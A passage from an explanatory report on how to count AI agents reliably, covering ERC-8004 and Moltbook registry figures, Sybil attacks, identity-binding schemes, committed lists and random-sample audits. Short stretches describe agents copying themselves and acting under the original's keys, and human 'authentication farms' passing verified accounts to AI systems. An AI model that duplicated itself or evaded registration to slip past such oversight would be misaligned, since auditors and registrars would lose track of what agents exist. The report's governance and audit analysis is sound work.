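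Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They used each entry's history of changes to find its current file address, then tried to download the file. Anyone can recount the entries from the public record, so this total is easier to verify than Moltbook's, but no one can tell from the record how many entries correspond to a working agent.

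| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No file address | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Created in batches | 48.3% | Under 0.1% | 7.8% |
| Owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |

An entry without a file may be honest. Xiong and colleagues accept that people may want to reserve an identity before launching an agent. But most owners who added a file address later did so within a day, so an entry that has been empty for weeks will probably stay empty.

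### Did anyone check that the services work?

The 3%, 4% and 15% are the shares of entries whose file declared a service, though the paper's abstract calls these services "live". Xiong and colleagues describe downloading each file, checking that it carries the exact label the standard requires, and counting the services it lists, but they don't mention contacting those services. A company could shut down its agent and still pass if the file remained online.

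Even a successful download is weak evidence on BNB Smart Chain, because for 81% of entries the address contains the whole file. The file therefore stays available on the blockchain whatever happens to the agent. This probably helps explain why the chain has by far the highest share of valid files but so few that list a service.

The check can also miss working agents, since a file with a slightly wrong label fails, but this seems to change the count only a little. Applying the percentages to each chain gives about 12,000 entries with a valid file and a service, or 7% of the total. Including services listed in files with the wrong label raises this to about 14,000.

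Xiong and colleagues came closer to a live test in an appendix, where they recorded whether a standard web location, known as ".well-known", resolved for each entry. It resolved for 1.9% of entries on Base, 1.2% on Ethereum and almost none on BNB Smart Chain. But a location that resolves only shows that something is online there, and an agent could presumably work without one.

The same appendix classes 0.9% of all entries, or about 1,600, as "genuine". To qualify, an entry needed a relatively complete file and an owner who did something with it after set-up, such as updating it or replying to a review. That seems too strict for counting working agents, because an owner whose agent runs smoothly may have no reason to return to its entry.

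### Who registered all these agents?

On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created 15,607 entries, nearly half of the chain's total. The largest added 182. A company with 182 working agents might well register them together, so a batch doesn't prove that its entries are empty. Someone can also register many agents one at a time. On BNB Smart Chain, only 22 entries came from batches, but one unidentified address received 3,200 through single registrations.

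Ownership is very unequal on Ethereum and Base, and much more even on BNB Smart Chain. However, two description templates account for 85.2% of the BNB Smart Chain agents with a usable description, so the more even ownership may not be a sign of a healthier registry. Thousands of people may have used the same service to create similar trading agents, or a few people may have spread their agents over thousands of wallets. The ownership figures would look much the same in either case.

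Repeated descriptions are common across all three chains. Xiong and colleagues found usable descriptions for 98,702 agents, but only 14,530 different texts, and the 50 most common texts covered 77.3% of those agents. Still, the number of distinct descriptions is a poor measure of the number of agents, because a firm that runs a hundred identical assistants for a hundred customers could reasonably use the same text for all of them.

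Some of the concentration has innocent explanations, so an auditor would be wrong to treat every large registrant as a source of fake agents. A platform called Nookplot received 6,975 entries on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, so it seems to have been registering agents for other people. Another, Execution Market, transferred 125 of its 194 entries to 40 addresses. Olas kept all 605 of its entries, but each is linked to a different service on the blockchain.

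This evidence has limits too. One person can hold many addresses, so the 6,909 addresses may have fewer owners. The platforms that Xiong and colleagues could identify account for less than 6% of all entries, most of them on Base. On Ethereum, where batches matter most, the largest recipient they list is an unidentified address with 2,500 entries.

Adding the counts from the three chains could count some agents more than once. The files of 629 agents list registrations on at least two chains. Removing these duplicates would barely change the total, but nobody has verified the listings, and an owner can register the same agent twice without disclosing it.

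### Do reviews show that an agent is real?

ERC-8004 also lets people and agents review the agents they have used, but these reviews seem to be weak evidence that an agent works. The three chains had 34,461 reviewed agents in total, almost three times the number with a valid file and a service. On Base alone, reviewers had rated 28,592 agents, but only about 8,000 listed any service when Xiong and colleagues checked. Some of the others may have offered one earlier, but it's unlikely that 20,000 had.

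The standard stops owners from reviewing an agent with the wallet that owns it, but they can still review it from another wallet. It also doesn't require proof that a reviewer used the agent. At least 98.7% of reviews on each chain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Submitting a review on Base typically cost a quarter of a cent.

Xiong and colleagues also traced where reviewers' wallets got their first funds. On Base, 90.6% of reviewers shared a source with others, which they treat as a sign of Sybil identities (many accounts under one party's control). When they removed those reviewers' ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had none left. Some of these reviewers may be independent, since strangers can also share a source of funds, for example by buying their first coins from the same exchange. Still, an auditor shouldn't treat a review on ERC-8004 as evidence that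 an agent exists.

A payment to the agent would be better evidence, but payments are hard to match to registry entries. Several agents may share a wallet, and some payments go through a common account before reaching the provider. Most of the work also happens off the blockchain, so the public record doesn't capture it.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard define a single liveness check, based on whether the file address works and whether the file is valid, so that directories can hide placeholder entries. This would hide the empty entries, but about 98,000 entries have a valid file, and most of those don't list a service. A proper liveness check would have to contact the agent and see whether it responds.

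### From the headline totals to better-supported ones

The best-supported total for Moltbook is about 185,000 accounts that have ever posted or commented, because two independent datasets agree on it. The number of accounts that wrote ordinary language is closer to what most people would imagine as a community of agents, but it comes from Ayan alone. For ERC-8004, the best-supported total is the roughly 12,000 entries with a valid file that lists a service. The approximate figures in the table are the published percentages multiplied by each chain's total.

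| Registry | What the number counts | Number | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | Registered agents, mid-February | Over 2.8 million | Whether they ever did anything |
| Moltbook | Agents that posted or commented by 6 October | 184,909 | Whether an AI model ran them |
| Moltbook | Agents that posted in ordinary language by 29 March | 62,779 | How many people were behind them |
| ERC-8004 | Entries on three blockchains, 13 May | 173,473 | Whether they describe an agent |
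| ERC-8004 | Entries with a file address | About 129,000 | Whether the file is available and valid |
| ERC-8004 | Entries with a valid file | About 98,000 | Whether the agent offers a service |
| ERC-8004 | Entries with a valid file that lists a service | About 12,000 | Whether the service responds |

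## How far can identity checks and registration limit inflated counts?

Moltbook and ERC-8004 both let people add entries for almost nothing, and Moltbook's links between agents and owners are weak. A stricter registry would link each agent to a principal with evidence that others can check (identity binding) and limit how many agents each principal can register. Anyone who wanted to inflate the count would then need false principals as well as false agents, and a good identity check would make false principals expensive to obtain.

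### Why a registry needs a trusted authority

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that computers on a large network can't determine by themselves whether two principals are really different. Without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can pose as many, except under assumptions that no large network would meet.

Douceur considers a computer that gets information about other machines only through the messages they send. With no authority to consult, it can test identities itself or accept those that others vouch for.

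A useful test has to set a task that one machine couldn't do alone. The computer running the test might send each identity a puzzle with a short deadline, but a powerful machine can solve several puzzles in time. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present ρ identities, so a server 500 times as powerful as the weakest laptop could pass as 500 laptops. The tests also have to happen at the same time. Otherwise, one machine can solve the puzzles one after another and present any number of identities.

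Vouching has similar problems. If a newcomer needs q accepted members to vouch for it, any q dishonest members can admit an unlimited number of false identities. Even one weak machine can gain extra identities if the honest members don't coordinate their tests. With 1,000 honest members and a q of 10, it could have 100 identities (1,000 / 10).

These methods work only if all participants have nearly equal resources and test each other at the same time, and if the number of members vouching for each newcomer exceeds the number of dishonest members. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic. They seem even less realistic now that anyone can rent a large amount of computing power for an hour.

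Some systems depend on an authority in ways that aren't obvious. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on ICANN, which oversees how those addresses are allocated. A proposed change to the addressing rules, unrelated to the network, would have removed much of the protection this gave.

An authority still needs a way to tell people apart, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for this. In practice the authority needs a manual or in-person process, which can be slow and costly, and it also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

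### Agents have no body to check

An authority can ask people to appear in person at an office, where a clerk might notice if someone came twice. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to prove that someone is human, which relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography. But an in-person check can't tell one AI agent from another, because agents can't appear in person.

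Agents are also very easy to copy, whereas a second human identity requires another person or a convincing forgery. Douceur's puzzles wouldn't help much either, since they test how much computing power a reporter has, and one powerful machine can solve them for many supposed agents.

The number of registered identities is growing quickly. In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) put the total in blockchain-based AI markets at over 550,000 by October 2026. That is more than three times the number Xiong and colleagues found on three blockchains in May, although the newer figure may cover more blockchains.

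To limit inflated counts, a registry therefore has to check the people or companies behind the agents, which has also become harder. Adler and colleagues report that AI systems can solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and can produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a driving licence.

### Registering an agent, step by step

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which people register their agents with a central service called the Provider. The system is a research prototype, but its protocol shows in detail what registration can establish.

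Suppose Alice wants to register a calendar agent. She first creates a pair of keys for herself, a private one for signing and a public one that others can use to check her signatures. An outside certificate authority issues a certificate linking the public key to her email address, which serves as her user name. The Provider then asks an outside identity service to confirm that she is a real person, checks that no existing account uses her email address, and opens an account for her.

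Alice next creates keys that let the agent communicate securely and control who contacts it. She writes a record containing the agent's name, device, network address and public keys, and signs it with her own private key. The agent's full identifier is her email address followed by the name she chose.

The Provider checks the certificates and signatures. It also checks that no other entry has the same identifier or the same combination of device name and network location. If these checks pass, it stores the record under Alice's account, signs it, and sends her the signature as proof of registration.

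| Step | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| User verification | An outside service accepted the user as human, and the email address is new to the Provider | That the user has no other account under another address |
| Key generation | Whoever holds the private key can sign as this user or agent | That two keys belong to two people, or that only one person has a copy |
| Signed agent record | The user's key approved this name, location and set of keys | That an AI model runs at that location |
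| Uniqueness check | No two entries share an identifier or location | That two entries are different agents in any other respect |
| Registry entry | The Provider accepted the record | That the agent still exists |

The computing required wouldn't discourage anyone from registering false agents. Syros and colleagues found that each registration takes the Provider about 0.2 seconds, so a million would take roughly two and a half days even if it handled them one at a time. The human check is the only step likely to require much effort or money. In SAGA, the outside service performs that check, and Syros and colleagues assume that it works.

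Syros and colleagues seem to overstate SAGA's protection when they claim that it prevents Sybil attacks by requiring each agent to have a unique identity and a registration. The system does stop an agent from registering copies of itself without a human, and it links every entry to a user account. But SAGA sets no maximum number of agents per user, so a user could register a thousand agents that she doesn't have. She might also open several accounts with different email addresses, unless the identity service noticed.

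*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), a later design that shares two authors with SAGA, states this dependence more openly. It assumes that users are trustworthy and that the certificate authority can tell humans from bots. It also warns that copies of an agent make Sybil-style attacks possible if the copies can appear as distinct identities.

### How much inflation does a limit allow?

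Suppose a registry allows at most k agents per principal, and a reporter can obtain F false principals. The number of false agents it can register under them is limited by

false agents ≤ k × F

If each false principal costs c dollars and the reporter has a budget of B dollars, F can't exceed B / c.

Suppose a reporter has $10,000 to spend on false identities and can register k = 10 agents under each one. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per identity, the reporter can obtain 100,000 false principals and register 1,000,000 false agents. If a better check raises the price to an equally illustrative $50, the reporter can obtain 200 false principals and register 2,000 false agents. The cost of each false agent rises from one cent to $5.

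Whether 2,000 false agents matter depends on how many real ones there are. They would triple the count on a platform with 1,000 real agents but add less than 7% on one with 30,000. The price of a false identity is also hard to find out. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground market for registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year in 2022, which is too wide a range to help much in setting c.

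The formula assumes that a reporter can't add agents to the accounts of real customers. If a platform has 1,000 customers who use three agents each, and k is 10, it could add 7,000 false entries without inventing a single principal. SAGA's signed records prevent this, provided that only the customers hold their private keys. A platform that creates and stores its customers' keys could sign the false entries itself.

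Real customers can also register agents they don't use, as the retail chain did on the invented platform. Identity binding would not flag the chain's 8,100 entries, because their owner is genuine.

That platform also shows how hard it is to choose k. A limit of 10 would force each of the 39 small businesses to leave out 90 of its 100 agents. A limit of 100 would suit them but not the chain. If the registry set k at 8,100 for everyone, a reporter who bought 200 false principals at $50 each could register 1.62 million false agents, which is worse than the 10-cent check with a limit of 10.

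A registry could instead set a low limit for everybody and raise it for principals who pass a stricter check. The chain might have to show its company accounts, or pay a deposit for each agent beyond the first hundred. Legitimate owners of many agents would have to spend some time and money, but they would not be shut out.

### Which identity check should a registry use?

A cheap identity check lets almost everyone in, including people who register again under other names. Adler and colleagues discuss the weaknesses of email addresses, phone numbers, payment cards and identity documents. The table adds social accounts and deposits, and its costs are rough judgements.

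| Check | Cost of another identity | Whom it may exclude | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Almost nothing | Very few people | Little, but a reused address links accounts on different sites |
| Social account | Low, unless the platform checks its users | People who avoid the platform | The user's profile and perhaps years of posts |
| Phone number | Low, since virtual numbers are easy to get | People without their own phone | A number that can help others track the user |
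| Payment card | Low to moderate, since virtual cards exist | People without a bank account | Usually a name and billing details |
| State identity document | High in person, lower online, where forged or bought images may pass | People without papers | Legal identity |
| Personhood credential | High, if the issuer prevents repeat enrolment | People no issuer can or will enrol | Very little, by design |
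| Financial deposit | Whatever the registry sets | People who can't spare the money | Depends on the method of payment |

A deposit is a weaker deterrent if the registry returns it, because tying up $50 for a month at 5% annual interest costs only about 20 cents. A reporter with $10,000 could still cover deposits for only 200 false principals at once, but would get nearly all the money back after the audit. For deposits to deter this, the registry would have to hold them for long periods or confiscate them when it found a false entry.

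Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials as a way to limit accounts without collecting names. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person who hasn't already received a credential from it, then issues one that the person can use on many websites. Cryptography lets each site confirm that the credential is valid and hasn't already been used there, without learning whose it is. The issuer can't see where people use their credentials, and two sites can't link their records of the same person, even if they cooperate.

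A registry could use this to cap the number of agents per person without knowing anyone's name. However, the privacy protection makes it harder to count people across platforms. If two platforms each report 10,000 principals, the total could be anywhere from 10,000 to 20,000 people, and an auditor couldn't use the credentials to narrow the range.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one becomes too powerful, and each would give a person at most one credential. Someone who enrolled with five issuers could therefore register 50 agents under a limit of 10 per credential. Having a choice of issuer seems worth this increase, as long as the auditor multiplies the per-credential limit by the number of issuers.

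The credentials have two other weaknesses for counting agents. They certify human beings, but many agents act for companies, and one person can set up many companies. People may also sell or lend their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service lets people use a credential without limit. People in these farms would verify accounts and then hand them to AI systems. Limits on use and regular re-verification would make borrowed identities more expensive but wouldn't eliminate them.

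Personhood credentials are still mostly a proposal. Adler and colleagues recommend pilots, perhaps building on digital driving licences, and mention existing projects with similar aims, including British Columbia's Person Credential. The credentials would also not identify the agents themselves. Chan and colleagues note that proof of personhood in general identifies a unique human but not an AI system.

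### IDs for the agents themselves

Chan and colleagues propose giving each running instance its own ID. The ID would contain a unique identifier and other information, such as the company running the instance, the results of safety tests, or a link to past incidents. It could also record which instance, if any, created this one. An auditor could use that record to sort the 600 copies running at noon on the invented platform into 180 agents and 420 sub-agents.

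Other people need to be able to trust the ID. Chan and colleagues consider three kinds of attack: changing an ID on its way to the recipient, forging one in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to the wrong instance. Encryption and digital signatures can help against all three. They can't help if the company that issues the IDs is dishonest, because it could correctly sign IDs for 10,000 instances that never ran. Chan and colleagues list trust in the issuer as a separate requirement.

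Other researchers have found the proposal incomplete in different ways:

- Arbel and colleagues regard it as an answer to thin identity, but not to thick identity, which separates agents by their goals.
- Syros and colleagues object that nobody had built or tested it.
- Avizheh and colleagues argue that an identity an outsider can verify isn't enough, and that cryptography must also tie the agent to its user.
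- *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) leaves open when an ID should identify the user, whether some IDs belong in a registry, and how to avoid the known problems of certificate authorities.

Most counts don't need thick identity, so the first objection doesn't matter for them. The objection about users matters more, because an ID that isn't tied to a principal doesn't limit how many IDs one party can create. Chan and colleagues would allow IDs to include user details, but think this may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings. They recommend limited experiments rather than a universal requirement.

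### AI-run companies, cross-checks and standards

Arbel and colleagues propose registering companies instead of agents. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be a legal entity run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans. It could own property, sign contracts and appear in court. Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, and only actions carrying it would count as the company's. The AI manager could give other AI systems limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $500 but not to sell a building.

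An auditor could count A-corps and their owners, but one A-corp might use three AI agents or 30,000. Arbel and colleagues, however, aim to count independent actors. They expect AI managers to share control only with systems that have the same goals, because a manager with other goals could waste the company's money and computing power. Badly organised A-corps would lose their resources and disappear. Eventually each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent with consistent goals, so counting A-corps would amount to counting agents in the thick sense.

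This could take a long time, and it depends on AI systems being able to recognise which other systems share their goals. It also would not stop one person from owning a thousand A-corps. The registry would reveal the common owner only if the identity check on owners was good enough.

A-corps don't exist yet. Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption wouldn't be enough, and they discuss legal mandates. Some company law would also have to change. Delaware, for example, requires directors to be human.

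Another proposal, in *Multi-Source Corroboration for AI Agent Discovery* (Chandra, 2026), is to query several registries about the same agent from several points on the network and compare their responses. The procedure reports an omission if one registry lists the agent and another responds that it has no record of it. It also reports when a registry gives different responses to different observers. A failure to respond doesn't count as a denial that the agent exists, and a disagreement becomes "confirmed" only if it lasts longer than normal updates should take.

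The procedure starts from a list of agents to look up, so it can catch a registry that drops an agent the auditor already knows about, but it can't find an agent that no list contains. It is also weak against inflation, because registries that all list the same invented agent will match, and an agent that appears in only one registry may be genuine.

Chandra's July 2026 document is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It is, by its own terms, only a work in progress, and it expires in January 2027 unless someone updates or replaces it.

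Most blockchain standards for agents are also at an early stage. Xia and colleagues found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents had reached final status. One standard they describe, ERC-8126, lets agents register themselves, go through several layers of verification and receive a risk score from 0 to 100. People can use a standard before it is final, as they have with ERC-8004.

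*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other safety controls depend on.

Registries will also need to replace some of their cryptography. According to Avizheh and colleagues, a draft from the US standards body NIST recommends phasing out several common signature methods from 2030 and disallowing them after 2035, because quantum computers could break them. SAGA relies on such methods, so a registry launched today with the same design would have to issue new keys to every user and agent within a few years, and could lose track of owners who didn't respond.

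### Exclusion, surveillance and the power of the registrar

Strict identity checks can exclude people with a legitimate reason to run an agent. Adler and colleagues note that payments burden people with low incomes the most. Exclusion also makes the count less accurate, because people who can't register may run their agents anyway. Chan and colleagues think services should still admit AI systems without IDs, perhaps with tighter limits on what they can do. That seems fair, but the registry would then count only the agents whose owners chose to register.

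Registration can also expose people to surveillance. Adler and colleagues worry that governments and companies will respond to AI-driven deception by linking people's legal identities to everything they do online, and they point to a Chinese proposal for such a national system. Even SAGA reveals more than it needs to, because Alice's email address is part of her agent's identifier and every agent that deals with hers can learn it. The Provider can also see which agents ask to contact one another.

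An auditor doesn't need most of this information. To check a limit of 10 agents per person, the auditor only needs to know that entries 1 to 10 have the same owner and entry 11 has a different one. A registry could use pseudonyms for this and keep names, if it needs them at all, for investigators with legal authority. But pseudonyms make it harder for outsiders to notice when a dishonest registrar has invented owners.

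A single registrar would have a lot of power even if it were honest. In SAGA, the Provider hands out the keys agents need to make first contact, so an owner it refuses to register can't take part. Syros and colleagues say SAGA could support several Providers if someone first designed the protocols between them. Having several registrars would also bring back double counting unless they compared their lists of owners.

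These drawbacks are easier to justify for some uses than for others. Chan and colleagues think IDs make most sense where AI systems could have a large effect, such as when they move money or contact real people. A discussion site for agents probably doesn't need to check passports, but it shouldn't advertise its registration count as a number of independent users.

It's sometimes possible to make false identities harmless instead of preventing them. Zhang and colleagues designed a payment system in which each participant limits how much it trusts particular others. If honest participants extend $20 of trust in total to a dishonest group, they can't have more than $20 at risk with it at any given time, however many identities the group creates. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limit. The system still needs some participants whom everyone assumes to be honest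 at the start, so Douceur's argument partly applies. It also doesn't measure how many agents there are, but a market mainly concerned with preventing fraud may not need that number.

### Agents that never run, and agents nobody registers

Even a perfect identity check only establishes who owns an entry. Alice could delete her calendar agent the day after registering it, and the entry would remain until she deactivated it. The Provider would have some evidence of activity, because agents in SAGA must periodically request new keys to keep contacting others. An agent that hadn't requested any for six months might have been deleted, or might still be running without contacting other agents.

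Registration helps even less with finding agents that aren't on the list. If an agent in SAGA copies itself, the copy can't get its own entry, but it can use the original's keys. Syros and colleagues consider this safe because the copy can do no more than the original could. But an auditor can't tell from an entry whether it stands for one running agent or many.

A registry can pressure owners to register their agents by making registration useful. Agents outside SAGA can't contact those inside it, an A-corp's actions would have no legal force without its certificate, and websites could slow down visitors without an ID. These incentives work only for agents that need something from outsiders. The roughly 30,000 agents that Anthropic reported on one internal platform edit code and run experiments for the company. If Anthropic left half of them off a public registry, websites and business partners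 would have no reason to notice.

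## How can an auditor test a declared total without examining every agent?

An auditor can estimate how many entries on a list are false by checking a few hundred at random, provided the reporter can't change the list after learning which entries will be checked. The reporter must therefore finalize its list first. The auditor then removes duplicates, tests a random sample, and compares the list with an independent one to look for agents the reporter left out. Cryptographers, ecologists and arms-control experts developed most of these methods for counting other things, and some work better for agents than others.

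### Fixing the list

A reporter can commit to its list without revealing it by publishing the list's hash, a short string that a hash function computes from a text of any length. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different hash, and for a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) estimates that finding such a pair by brute force would take about 2^128 attempts for a 256-bit hash. A reporter that publishes its list's hash, called a commitment, on 30 September therefore can't substitute another list in October. The reporter should add a long random number to the text before hashing it, or outsiders could guess likely entries and see whether the hashes match.

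A Merkle tree lets the reporter prove that one entry is on the list without revealing all the others. A single hash of the whole list would require revealing every entry. To build the tree, the reporter hashes each entry separately, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. In 2014 Gregory Maxwell proposed a version for Bitcoin exchanges that also adds up amounts as the hashes are combined. The same design can add up numbers of agents.

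Suppose the invented platform had only four customers: a bakery, a florist and a garage with 100 agents each, and the retail chain with 8,100.

| Node | Agents | What goes into its hash |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 100 | Its record and a random number |
| Florist | 100 | Its record and a random number |
| Garage | 100 | Its record and a random number |
| Retail chain | 8,100 | Its record and a random number |
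| Left pair | 200 | The bakery's and florist's counts and hashes |
| Right pair | 8,200 | The garage's and chain's counts and hashes |
| Root | 8,400 | Both pairs' counts and hashes |

The platform publishes only the root, which consists of the total (8,400) and a hash. To let the bakery check its entry, the platform sends it the random number from that entry, the florist's count and hash, and the right pair's count and hash. The bakery hashes its own record, combines the result with the florist's to get the left pair, and combines that with the right pair to get the root. If the count comes to 8,400 and the hash matches the published one, the platform has included the bakery's 100 agents in the total. The numbers and hashes the bakery received are its inclusion proof.

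Inclusion proofs stay short even for long lists, because doubling the number of entries adds only one step. A list of 12,000 entries needs 14 steps, and a list of 2.8 million, the number of agents Moltbook claimed, needs 22.

Maxwell's original design put only the sum of two counts into the hash above them, so a platform could have told the bakery that the florist had no agents, and the florist that the bakery had none. Both would have calculated a total of 100 for the left pair instead of 200, and both checks would have passed. *Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities* (Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues, 2020) uses a corrected version that hashes the two counts separately. It also requires proof that no count is negative, since an invented customer with −8,000 agents would cancel out most of the chain's. *Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges* (Chalkias,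 Chatzigiannis and Ji, 2022) found that a number of high-profile exchanges had still implemented such proofs incorrectly.

The basic tree also leaks information, because the bakery learns how many agents the florist has. Chalkias and colleagues prevent this by replacing each visible number v with a Pedersen commitment, g^v × h^r, where g and h are fixed public values and r is a secret random number. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum:

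(g^v₁ × h^r₁) × (g^v₂ × h^r₂) = g^(v₁ + v₂) × h^(r₁ + r₂)

The bakery can then check the addition without seeing anybody else's count.

All of this assumes that everyone sees the same root. Otherwise, a platform could show its customers one list and the auditor another. *The Agent Record* (1F916 Maintainer, 2026) describes a registry of more than 600 agents that signs a new root every five minutes. Outside witnesses check that each version only adds to the previous one, then publish their own signatures where the registry can't alter them. If the registry rewrote its history, the new version would conflict with what the witnesses had signed.

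*The Agent Record* is a draft, and nobody has independently rebuilt its checking software yet. The project's own review found an error in the software that would have let someone forge proofs for extremely large logs. 1F916 Maintainer warns that a commitment proves only that a record hasn't changed, not that it was true. A reporter can, for example, commit to a list of 12,000 agents that don't exist.

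### Why proofs built for exchanges miss invented entries

Cryptocurrency exchanges hold coins for their customers, and some have collapsed without enough to pay everyone back. Several large exchanges now publish a proof of liabilities, which commits them to a total owed and lets each customer check that the total includes their correct balance. An exchange that is short of coins is tempted to leave balances out, but the customers it leaves out have good reason to complain.

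The more customers check, the harder it is to omit balances unnoticed. If k randomly chosen customers out of N check their entries, Chalkias and colleagues show that an exchange that falsifies t balances has at most this chance of getting away with it:

(1 − k/N)^t

*Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) reports that earlier researchers argued it was enough for a small share of customers, such as 0.05%, to check that they were included. At that rate, an exchange that left out 6,000 customers would have about a 95% chance of being caught, but one that left out 100 large accounts would have only about a 5% chance.

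The formula also assumes that the exchange can't tell who will check. Mohamed and Karame point out that an exchange might predict this or make a deal with a customer. In their example, Alice lets the exchange record her balance as zero until the audit ends, in return for being first in line to withdraw her money. She takes little risk, because if the exchange breaks its promise, she can still check her entry and complain that it cheated her.

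A similar arrangement could greatly reduce a declared count of agents. If the retail chain agreed to be left out, the total would fall from 12,000 to 3,900, and all 39 small businesses would still find their entries correct.

Mohamed and Karame would require the owner of an entry to sign every change to it, and auditors could verify the signatures for the whole list at once. Alice would then have to sign the change that erased her balance, so she couldn't later claim to be a victim. This should deter customers from hiding money but may not deter them from hiding agents. Alice could lose everything in her account by signing, while a chain that signed a statement that it had no agents could keep using all 8,100.

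Inclusion proofs don't help against inflation, because only real customers check their entries. All 40 real businesses could find their entries correct while the list contained another 5,000 agents that the platform had made up. Chalkias and colleagues explicitly limit their design to cases where the reporter has no incentive to raise the total. Their security proof doesn't cover cheating that only raises it, since an exchange that overstates its debts harms only itself. The design also adds fake customers with zero balances to hide the number of real ones. These don't affect a sum of money, but they would make a count of accounts useless unless the auditor could identify them.

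Some exchanges use newer cryptography to prove to anyone that their totals are added up correctly. *LPOR* (2026), a proposal for proofs that are easier to use, notes that outsiders can't recompute an exchange's total from the root of an ordinary Merkle tree. Binance therefore publishes a separate proof that the committed balances add up to the stated total. According to Mohamed and Karame, a 32-core machine reportedly needs about a minute to create one for 700 customers. At that speed, a list of 12,000 entries would take 17 minutes and one of 1.5 million about a day and a half. The proof would show that the sum was right even if most of the entries were made up, so the auditor still has to examine some of them to find out whether they are real.

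### Removing duplicates

An auditor who can see the whole list should remove duplicates before drawing a sample. In *Secure and Efficient Metering*, Naor and Pinkas (1998) suggested a similar audit for website visits, in which a site commits to signed confirmations from its visitors and an agency checks some at random. To stop the site from using one confirmation twice, they proposed making it sort the entries, which puts identical ones next to each other.

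Sorting finds exact copies, but it misses an agent registered under two different names. To catch those, the auditor can compare keys, network addresses and owners. What counts as a duplicate also depends on the counting rule. The retail chain's agents are one entry in a count of configurations but 8,100 in a count of registered agents.

Sampling is a poor way to find duplicates. If the platform had listed 600 agents twice, 1,200 of its 12,000 entries would belong to a pair, but a random sample of 400 would contain fewer than one complete pair on average. Each duplicate entry would also pass an individual test because its agent exists. An auditor who can't see the whole list could instead ask for a cryptographic proof that no identifier appears twice, but an agent with two identifiers would still count twice.

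### Drawing the sample and testing it

The auditor should choose which entries to test only after the reporter has committed to the list, and neither side should be able to influence the choice. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), suggests using public random numbers to choose missile silos for inspection. An auditor could choose agents the same way, by announcing in advance that a particular public random number, published the day after the commitment, will determine which entries to test.

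For each sampled entry, the auditor needs to check whether the agent exists and belongs to the listed owner. To test whether it exists, the auditor can ask it to sign a new random message with its registered key. A recording of an earlier response would fail because the message would be different. The auditor can also set a short task that the agent should be able to do. To test ownership, the auditor can contact the owner without going through the reporter and ask for the kinds of identity evidence that a strict registry would require.

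The test should depend on what the reporter claims to have counted. If the reporter claims that 12,000 agents are registered, an agent that takes a day to start up from stored files should pass. If the claim is that 180 agents were working at noon, the auditor has to test them at noon or rely on logs. The tests should also run at about the same time, as with Douceur's puzzles, or one running agent could answer for many entries in turn. The reporter might also start extra agents just for the inspection.

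An agent that fails a check once may only be offline, so the auditor should decide beforehand how many times to try each agent and over how many days. Otherwise, the developer could dispute every failure after seeing the result.

### How many entries does the auditor need to check?

If a share f of the entries is false and the auditor tests n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

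1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the entries is false, the chance that n random draws all pick genuine entries is (1 − f)^n. If 5% of the entries are false, 59 draws give the auditor about a 95% chance of finding one. If 1% are false, the same chance takes 299 draws. The formula assumes that every false entry fails the test. If half of them pass, the auditor needs about twice as many draws.

| Share of entries that are false | Draws for a 95% chance of finding one | Draws if half of the false entries pass |
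|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The number of entries an auditor needs to test hardly depends on the length of the list, unless the sample is a large part of it. An auditor who tests 299 entries and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that less than about 1% are false, whether the list has 12,000 entries or 2.8 million. But that 1% would be 120 agents on the shorter list and 28,000 on the longer one.

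Finding one false entry proves that the list isn't perfect, which may not surprise anybody. The auditor will usually want to know how many there are. If 60 out of 400 randomly chosen entries are false, the best estimate is that 15% of the whole list is. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 11.5% and 18.5%. On a list of 12,000, that leaves about 10,200 genuine agents, give or take 420. Halving the margin would take four times as many tests.

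This margin covers only random sampling error. Suppose 5% of genuine agents also fail the test because they are offline or their owners don't reply. A list with no false entries would then produce about 20 failures in 400. If 60 entries fail, about 10.5% of the entries are false, rather than 15%. An auditor can estimate how often genuine agents fail by running the same test on agents that are known to exist.

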